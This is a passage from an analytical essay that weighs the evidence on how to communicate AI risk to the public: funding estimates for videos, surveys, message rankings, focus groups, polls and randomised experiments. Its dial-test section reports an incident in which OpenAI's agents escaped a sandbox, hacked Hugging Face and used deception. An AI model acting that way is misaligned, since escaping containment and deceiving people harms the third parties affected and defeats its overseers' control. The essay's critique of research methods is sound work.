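*AI 2027* also reached people who had not read it. In July 2025 the YouTube channel AI in Context turned the scenario into a film about half an hour long, which drew several million views. The channel belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose main funder has been Open Philanthropy. The film cost $126,000, of which about $75,000 was staff time.

That figure comes from Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, who tried to work out what donors get for their money. He allocates grants through Manifund, a funding platform that has backed AI safety videos, so he has an interest in the answer. His unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

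views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the time people spent watching. Where a creator supplied no data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. Each view of a half-hour film would then last about ten minutes, and a million views of a $126,000 film would provide 79 minutes per dollar, or about 1.3 cents a minute.

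The last three terms are judgements. Audience quality is 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher for someone with more influence, up to a suggested one billion for the US president. Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important message compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment is how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1.

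Abramovitch estimated that good channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, compared with about 8 minutes for YouTube advertising and 10 for paying people the world's average wage to watch. Only the figure for good channels includes quality multipliers, which exaggerates the gap. Leaving production costs out of the advertising figure has the opposite effect. Mox, which wanted to run a paid fellowship for video creators, used an estimate of about 120 minutes per dollar and called it "attention arbitrage".

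One creator in the ranking replied that Abramovitch had overstated his costs and badly undercounted his viewing time. Using the creator's own numbers raised his score from 18 to 389. They disagreed partly over whether to count his weeks of unpaid work as a cost, which Abramovitch did on principle. The creator also reported that viewers watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts on average, so the 33% assumption may overstate viewing time for long interviews by a factor of nearly three.

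Better data would fix those errors, but it would not fix the choice of unit. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high rating because people he consulted named Miles first, and a few said Miles's videos had helped lead them into AI safety careers. He did not hear from viewers who watched the same videos and were unmoved. The post *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos* contains the more basic objection that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act.

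### Does bluntness put people off?

Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called the book's title hyperbolic, and many people who see it in a shop probably react the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the complaint, writing, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." They believe the title is literally true, so they aren't exaggerating on purpose, but their sincerity doesn't make a passer-by more likely to open the book.

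Duleba had defended the tone in advance against advisers who told her to be more diplomatic and save MIRI's credibility. She answered that plenty of organisations already did that, that audiences can tell when someone is managing them, and that people will not take drastic action after hearing a mild message. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared MIRI's view with that of the incrementalists, who think a moderate tone preserves access to government, universities and industry. He noticed that each side sincerely holds its position and also believes that position makes better publicity. Because this belief is convenient for both sides, neither has much reason to test it.

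Trippenbach and colleagues think the book's title fails because, according to terror management theory, people reminded of death dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe. They also argue that most people underestimate exponential growth, so *AI 2027* feels unrealistic and is easy to reject. Both arguments are predictions from general psychology. The paper did not test them on readers of either work, though extinction ranked last among the themes in its own message test. Terror management theory is also shaky, since about twenty laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project failed to reproduce one of its classic findings. A month-by-month story may be one of the better remedies for underestimating exponential growth, because readers do not have to extrapolate for themselves.

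Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them, because it frightened a mass audience and, in their view, influenced policy. They explain that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. If they are right, a serious accident involving AI would make the book more persuasive.

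Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, found it more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent. A commenter quoted her review back at MIRI when it asked for donations. Another concern, raised in the discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, was that if the institute told everyone that alignment was very hard and companies then appeared to make progress, real or not, the public might stop listening to its other warnings. One reply was that people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong. Another was that its spokespeople use several arguments, and include this one because they think it is true.

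### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026) measured opinions directly in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had a further 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards. The researchers could match the responses of 89 people who completed both.

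The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

The median and mean differ so much because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th when they are ranked. If 44 people had chosen 60% or more before the talk and 45 had afterwards, one person changing their answer would have moved the median from 50% to 70%. The mean, which rose by 6 points, is therefore the better guide.

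Newcomers accounted for much of the movement:

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The one remaining person had never heard of the subject before, and moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, but two people out of ten are too few to show a pattern. The researchers also asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone impressed by Soares might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

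Chance is a poor explanation for 29 moves up and 6 down. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting model as it would be if moves in both directions were equally common. That doesn't explain why people moved. There was no control group, but this matters less over an hour than over a year, because hardly any news could have reached the audience in between. Politeness is a likelier problem, since people saw the same question again just after hearing a speaker argue for a high number. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it, as the researchers accept. They could have randomly assigned half the audience to answer only before the talk and half only afterwards, so that nobody had an earlier answer to revise.

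About half the people in the room are missing from the matched results, including 40 who answered only the first survey. They may have left unconvinced or not bothered to respond on their phones. Nobody contacted the audience weeks later, and the effects of persuasion often fade. Both authors were on stage, and Soares co-wrote the book and runs the institute promoting it. They disclose these roles, but an independent team would have had less at stake.

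The survey also had no question about whether participants would support a worldwide halt, the book's central demand. Participants said whether they agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, in the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about two people, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. A person who left the hall more frightened but still opposed to a treaty would therefore have counted as a success.

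The Harvard audience was also unlike the general public. At the start, 93% of the audience agreed with the sentence, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who avoid talk of death would mostly have stayed at home.

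## Choosing a message: three tests with American voters

Most Americans will never attend a lecture or read a book about AI risk. A campaign may get only a few seconds of their attention, and has to choose whether to talk about jobs, children or extinction. Between October 2025 and August 2026, three organisations tested messages and policies on Americans using a ranking exercise, focus groups and a poll, none of which had a control group.

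### Ranking eighteen messages

The Seismic Foundation's ranking exercise is in the same paper by Trippenbach and colleagues as the Google search data on extinction. The paper lists no funder. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

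They used MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Most people find this easier than ranking all 18. It also stops them from giving every message a high mark, as people often do on rating scales.

The usual way to score a message is:

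(times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

The survey produced 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) / 3,540, or +0.17. If people chose at random, each message would be picked as best in a quarter of its showings and as worst in another quarter, so it would score zero.

Every question adds one "best" and one "worst" to the totals, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero however good or bad the messages are. A negative score means that people preferred the other messages, and a campaign cannot tell from it whether the message would work on its own.

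Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, whose scores also varied least between wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract describes it as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups. Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to messages about weapons, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.

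With about 3,540 showings per message, chance would usually move a score by only 0.02 to 0.04. The choice of messages matters more, because each theme's score averages three messages and one bad line can lower it considerably. In the mental health theme, respondents disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without it the theme would have scored about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its presentation, but their own mental health result is a counterexample. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored higher or lower.

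The top score for jobs also needs careful interpretation, because people can find a message about jobs compelling and still not sign anything. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. In a British randomised trial described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, messages about job loss were less effective at moving people to act than messages about environmental harm.

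### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why the extinction message did poorly. The first two, that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, also appeared in their criticism of MIRI's book and *AI 2027*. The third is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, but nobody remembers an AI takeover, and the closest thing most people know is a film in which a hero fights killer robots.

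The message test recorded which messages people chose but not why, so it did not examine any of these explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate when people hear about AI.

Some of their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid reminders of death. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them outscored those about extinction. When the focus groups discussed children, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. Death seems to have made that theme more compelling. The self-reference effect better explains the results for messages about children, but it does less to explain those for weapons, since few Americans have personal experience of a biological or nuclear attack.

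A simpler possibility is that people rank a message last because they think it is false. The paper cites several surveys in which the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one part of the message at a time. For example, they could give half their participants a story about an AI accident that kills people and the other half the same story without the deaths. If fear of death is the obstacle, the version without deaths should persuade more people.

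### The dial tests and the Hugging Face incident

Disbelief was also the main obstacle in focus groups that Engagious, an opinion research firm, ran in the summer of 2026. The firm used dial tests, in which participants turn a handheld dial to show their approval from moment to moment as they hear a script. This shows researchers which sentences raise or lower approval.

Engagious tested scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), does not name the client or give group sizes or dial readings, so readers have only the firm's description of what happened.

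The July script began with familiar worries about AI, then told participants to take catastrophic risk seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. That is a problem for appeals such as the 2023 extinction statement, which depend on the authority of the people who sign them.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Engagious summarised the story as a model escaping its "sandbox", a sealed test environment, then hacking others and using deception. The full extent of the incident became public between the two rounds, while the firm was rewriting its script.

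Most participants had not known about the incident, and many were horrified. Participants compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and wrote that talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck people as fearmongering.

The new account may well have caused the improvement, but Engagious changed other things at the same time. The August script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It also called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber, which participants had rejected because they used AI and did not feel dumber. Engagious does not say whether it recruited new participants for August. Returning participants would already have heard much of the argument, while new ones might have been more worried from the start. The firm could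 have avoided these problems by randomly assigning people to hear either the executives' warnings or the Hugging Face story, with the rest of the script unchanged.

The incident shows that a leading company lost control of its agents during a test and that another company was harmed as a result. It is weaker evidence for the script's further claim that AI could threaten humanity by itself, which requires several more steps. A participant who approved of the whole script may have accepted those steps or may simply have been angry with OpenAI.

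Engagious tested six policies as well:

- tests of AI systems for risks by the Department of Energy
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local say over data centres

In July, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as a general idea than of these specific ones. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

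Participants also heard a script against regulation, which promised rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and presented AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. They believed little of it. However, there is no sign that opponents of regulation chose these arguments, and they might have chosen more persuasive ones. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, so a script about competition with China might have appealed to them. But most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

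### Guardrails, a ban or no rules

In the press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), the AI Policy Institute describes itself as a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) non-profit that conducts polling and research, and it names no donors. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels that people choose to join. The stated margin of error, 4.2 points, allows for chance but not for differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

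The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Respondents answered the question "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?" three times, each time with a different pair of options:

- "No regulation" meant that "AI systems themselves would not be subject to regulatory requirements", and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- "Regulatory guardrails" meant that companies "would be mandated to implement safety measures and security standards" for their most advanced models, "including preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control".
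- "Ban" meant that, "for the time being", it would be illegal to build "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence". Companies could build them only after more research had proved that they would be safe.

| Options offered | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
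| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |

The remaining respondents were not sure. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was guardrails. At least 42% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails, which makes sense if the ban was their second choice. A campaigner for a ban could truthfully cite 63% support, and an opponent 21%. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) sensibly interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition.

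The institute is less careful about its own preferred result. It writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the three pairs of options contain no argument against regulation. The guardrails option mentions bioweapons and loss of human control, while none of the options mentions cost, slower innovation or competition with China. Other questions in the poll did include such objections, and support in those was 71% for safety tests before release, 65% for a formal review process and 59% for national-security testing. All three are still large majorities, but smaller than 78%.

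"No regulation" is also an easier position to beat than that of many organisations that favour light rules, which say they want some kind of national framework. The milder alternatives in the poll did better, with voluntary review getting 22% against required review and company-set standards getting 24% against government-set ones. Those results are a better guide to how voters would respond to the industry's actual position, which would still lose heavily.

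The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports an earlier poll that offered four approaches at once, from a complete pause to free development. Mandatory safety measures won 80%, even though that option would have required a government board to certify new models before release. People often favour a middle option, and including a complete pause can make a demanding policy look moderate.

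The June poll also asked people to agree or disagree with single statements, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Yet only 21% preferred a quite similar ban to guardrails. The two questions draw the line in different places, because AI could become more powerful than it is today without becoming smarter than humans. But agreeing with a statement does not require people to give up anything else they want, and many people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them.

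Question order may also have affected the answers. If respondents saw the questions in their published order, they had already read about cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control before they chose between guardrails and no regulation. The institute does not mention dividing the sample at random, so the same people seem to have answered all three versions, and their first answer may have influenced the next.

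The poll's results on data centres can mislead when reported without the options voters were given. Asked to choose between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and no data centre at all, voters preferred none by 57% to 21%. When the data centre came with guardrails, including protections for workers, they accepted it by 47% to 38%. The press release calls that 47% "majority support", although it is less than half. The institute's report also states that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would accept a local data centre with guardrails, but the only alternative in that question was a data centre without rules. When voters could choose to have no data centre, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans accepted one with guardrails.

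### Does the word "ban" cost 20 points?

Campaigners who read these results might conclude that they should avoid the word "ban". Safe to Say, a service that drafts messages about AI policy, reports in *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* that a single word can reduce support by 9 to 20 points, and that "standards" does better than "ban" across the political spectrum. The page cites research on more than 60,000 people in 23 countries.

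That research was about climate change. Safe to Say credits it to the Potential Energy Coalition, a climate communications group, whose 23-country survey appeared in the report *Later is Too Late*. The coalition designed and analysed the survey with partners including the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication (Hadwen, 2023, *Review of Later is Too Late report*). National Observer reported that messages containing "mandate", "ban" or "phaseout" drew nine points less support on average than messages without those words. This accounts for the lower end of Safe to Say's range, but the guide does not explain which comparison produced the 20.

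The nine-point penalty is an average across three words, so the penalty for "ban" alone could be larger or smaller. People may also feel differently about losing a gas boiler, which they own and use, than about a company losing permission to train a larger model. The AI Policy Institute's guardrails option contained the word "mandated" and still won 78% against no regulation, although the institute did not test the same option without that word.

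Safe to Say's own tests do not fill the gap, because they run messages past 17 computer models of congressional staff, journalists and members of the public. Safe to Say acknowledges that this is neither polling nor a focus group. The best evidence on wording from real people discussing AI therefore comes from Engagious, which observed that conservatives were warier of "more regulation" than of particular rules. To measure how much the word "ban" reduces support, a pollster would have to describe the same AI policy to everyone and randomly vary only that word.

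### A popular message may change nobody's mind

Suppose 60% of the public already favours a law requiring safety tests. One message is that AI threatens jobs. Most people pick it as the most compelling, but they already believed it, so support for the law rises only to 61%. Another message describes AI agents escaping from a test. Most people find it less appealing, but it persuades a tenth of those who did not favour the law, and support rises to 64%. The jobs message would win a MaxDiff exercise and probably a dial test, even though the escape message would increase support for the law more.

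Detecting that difference requires a control group, which the randomised experiments on AI narratives have. A team with 18 messages might start with the cheaper methods, using MaxDiff to drop the weakest messages and a dial test to find confusing sentences, and then test the remaining messages against a control group. It should keep at least one message that people disliked, since that might be the one that changes minds.

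A message may also change what people believe without changing what they care about. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the full sample thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

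By those figures, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI. That means roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be slightly larger or could vanish. Either way, people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority.

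### Leading with jobs when the worry is extinction

Many people work on AI safety because they fear human extinction. If the public responds better to messages about jobs and children, these people have to decide whether to open with those subjects and how much to reveal about their own reasons.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns must begin with harms that people already recognise. They admit that this will seem wrong to fellow campaigners who joined the cause after hearing warnings of mortal danger, but they think such people are unusual. Their plan depends on what they call spillover. A law prompted by suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, and these measures could also help prevent a catastrophe. They acknowledge that lawmakers might instead stop at age limits and parental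 controls, or that opponents might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. They want campaigners to deliberately connect each harm to broader rules.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to the field, offers a British precedent. After Molly Russell died, a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to her death. Her father campaigned publicly, and the Online Safety Act that followed went well beyond the kind of content she had seen. One case led to broad rules, but those rules still dealt with harm from online platforms. Going from child safety to the control of superintelligence would be a much bigger step.

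The essay is less reliable on trends in public opinion. It says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the foundation's survey among polls in which concern held steady at around 60%. The two accounts may rely on different questions, but the fall is too uncertain for campaigners to cite as established.

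Other advocates favour messages about concrete harms because they want a larger movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. A July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by the think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO gives this approach some support. It found that voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families (Whittaker, 2026, *Proceed with Caution*).

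ControlAI's leaders fear half-measures and would still talk only about extinction, and Gretta Duleba defended similar bluntness at MIRI. Leicht warns that opponents will expose a movement's backers, and the same warning applies to its motives. Trippenbach and colleagues have made those motives easier to expose by publishing their strategy. An opponent of a child-safety bill could quote their paper to suggest that the bill's supporters are really worried about something else.

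How misleading it is to lead with jobs depends on what the campaigner believes and what the audience eventually hears. Someone who worries about both unemployment and extinction can honestly start with unemployment. Feigning concern for children, or denying a fear of extinction when asked, would be dishonest. The Engagious script falls between these cases. Participants heard about catastrophic risk within the same session, so nobody hid it from them. But the firm described its plan as tapping into present concerns and then using the credibility this earned "to introduce catastrophic risks", and some participants might have resented this if they had known.

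The two camps also want different laws, which may explain much of their disagreement about candour. Participants in the July dial tests supported testing, incident reporting and a kill switch whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants those measures can leave out extinction without losing much support. ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, but only 21% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to guardrails. A campaign about jobs and children alone would give the other 79% little reason to change their minds.

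## Randomised experiments on what AI narratives change

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, so a campaign could persuade its audience and still leave the public worse protected. Researchers have tested part of this argument in survey experiments. Others have tested experimentally whether a political speech about AI and jobs makes people want new laws or sign a petition for them.

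### The charge of distraction

The worry is older than ChatGPT. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed out that superintelligence is not the greatest risk just because it is easy to tell stories about. Many more people raised the worry after the pause letter and the extinction statement. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that October that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and lawmakers' attention. The House of Lords has taken a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which adds that wealthy countries' fear of extinction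 can hide the harm AI does in poorer ones.

Some of the critics worked in the industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could draw attention away from more immediate problems. Meta was releasing its most capable models for free at the time, so it stood to lose from rules based on the dangers of future models.

Some critics add that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, and that this is itself a distraction from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument. ChatGPT's success could have brought in the investment, and the faster AI development that followed could have increased fear of extinction, in which case the investment led to the fear. Even if warnings did attract money, it would not follow that anyone did less about present harms. The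 paper takes more seriously the concern that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract lawmakers.

Whether warnings about extinction distract from other AI problems also depends on whose attention we consider. A reader might worry less about biased hiring software after seeing an article about extinction, and an editor might drop a story about the software to make room for that article. Researchers can test the effect on readers in an experiment much more easily than the effect on editors.

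### Three experiments with news headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 readers, run between February and June 2024 by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

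Participants were randomly assigned to see five headlines, each with the opening lines of its story, on one of three topics: catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

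In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. This question mixed what AI could do with what it would do, so the later studies asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data, and adjusted their P values upwards to account for the number of tests. A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

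| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
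| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines moved people's view of catastrophic risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This change is modest, but people saw only five headlines.

If the headlines had distracted people, the effects on present harms would be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. That result alone would have given Hoes and Gilardi's critics a reasonable case, but Study 3 repeated the question and found a small rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a slight one. Study 3 also had no British participants, so it could not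 have detected a distraction effect that occurred only in Britain.

A harder problem is that participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate both extinction and biased software highly without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the earlier studies to rank the risks, but they based the article's conclusion on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

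Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. Headlines about extinction narrowed this gap slightly.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, who can become more worried about two things at once. It leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted, since these are limited and a parliamentary committee, for example, cannot hold two hearings at the same time. It contrasts the result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

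Two events from late 2023 show how hard it is to tell whether attention to catastrophic AI risk crowds out other concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects close to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. A critic could call that crowding out, but it could also be a division of labour, since the British organisers had said beforehand that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job losses.

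To measure how much warnings of extinction distract institutions from AI's present harms, researchers would need to know how many articles, grants and hearings those harms would have received without the warnings. They cannot work this out by comparing counts from before and after 2023, because ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

### The "Doomsday" readings

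In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people texts much longer than headlines. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that thinks or decides, changes readers' opinions, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that a single sitting could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage comparing AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

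The results cover 97 Americans who read this packet and passed a comprehension test. Hou and colleagues compared their answers before and after reading using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, so it can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence. Readers' views of AI's overall impact on society became more negative, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37).

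Beliefs about AI replacing human workers appeared not to change. The data were seven times more probable if these beliefs had stayed the same than if they had changed. This fits the Zurich finding, since fear of catastrophe did not displace the more ordinary worry about jobs. The result on loss of human control, a central theme of extinction warnings, was inconclusive.

The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigns for laws requiring safety tests before release. A reader who has come to doubt that tests work might prefer a ban or decide that no law will help.

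The result on testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read, always in the same order, and the later questions may have prompted more doubt on their own. Hou and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the Doomsday group's change with the change in 718 other people, who answered the same surveys before and after reading neutral articles about AI. Instead, they tested whether the Doomsday group's change differed from zero.

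### A politician's speech about AI and jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a politician takes up AI. Their discussion paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, has not been peer reviewed. It reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which the Italian province of Bolzano helped to fund. The team collected the data between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American presidential election.

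Participants read one of three short statements by a fictional politician, or no statement. All three were about the economy, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on extinction. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Everyone who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

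Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They also chose between three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or declined to sign any. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
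|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on demand for intervention. It also raised by 12.1 points the share of people who gave job losses as a reason, with most of the increase among people who had been optimistic about AI and work. The politician therefore persuaded people who had disagreed, rather than only reminding pessimists of their existing views.

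Battiston and colleagues asked about support for nine specific policies, including stricter regulation, a minimum wage, retraining and a tax on firms that use robots. All three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts, so the optimistic speech increased support for regulation about as much as the pessimistic one. Americans ranked messages about jobs highest in a study by Trippenbach and colleagues, but here a speech about job losses raised support for most of the policies that might address job losses no more than the other statements did.

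The effects also differed between countries. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, where the change could easily be due to chance. The optimistic statement lowered demand by 5.7 points in the United States and 2.4 in Germany, where the change could also be due to chance, and made almost no difference in Italy. Its overall effect, a fall of 2.6 points, loses statistical significance in a simpler test that does not adjust for participants' characteristics.

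### Does politicising AI reduce mobilisation?

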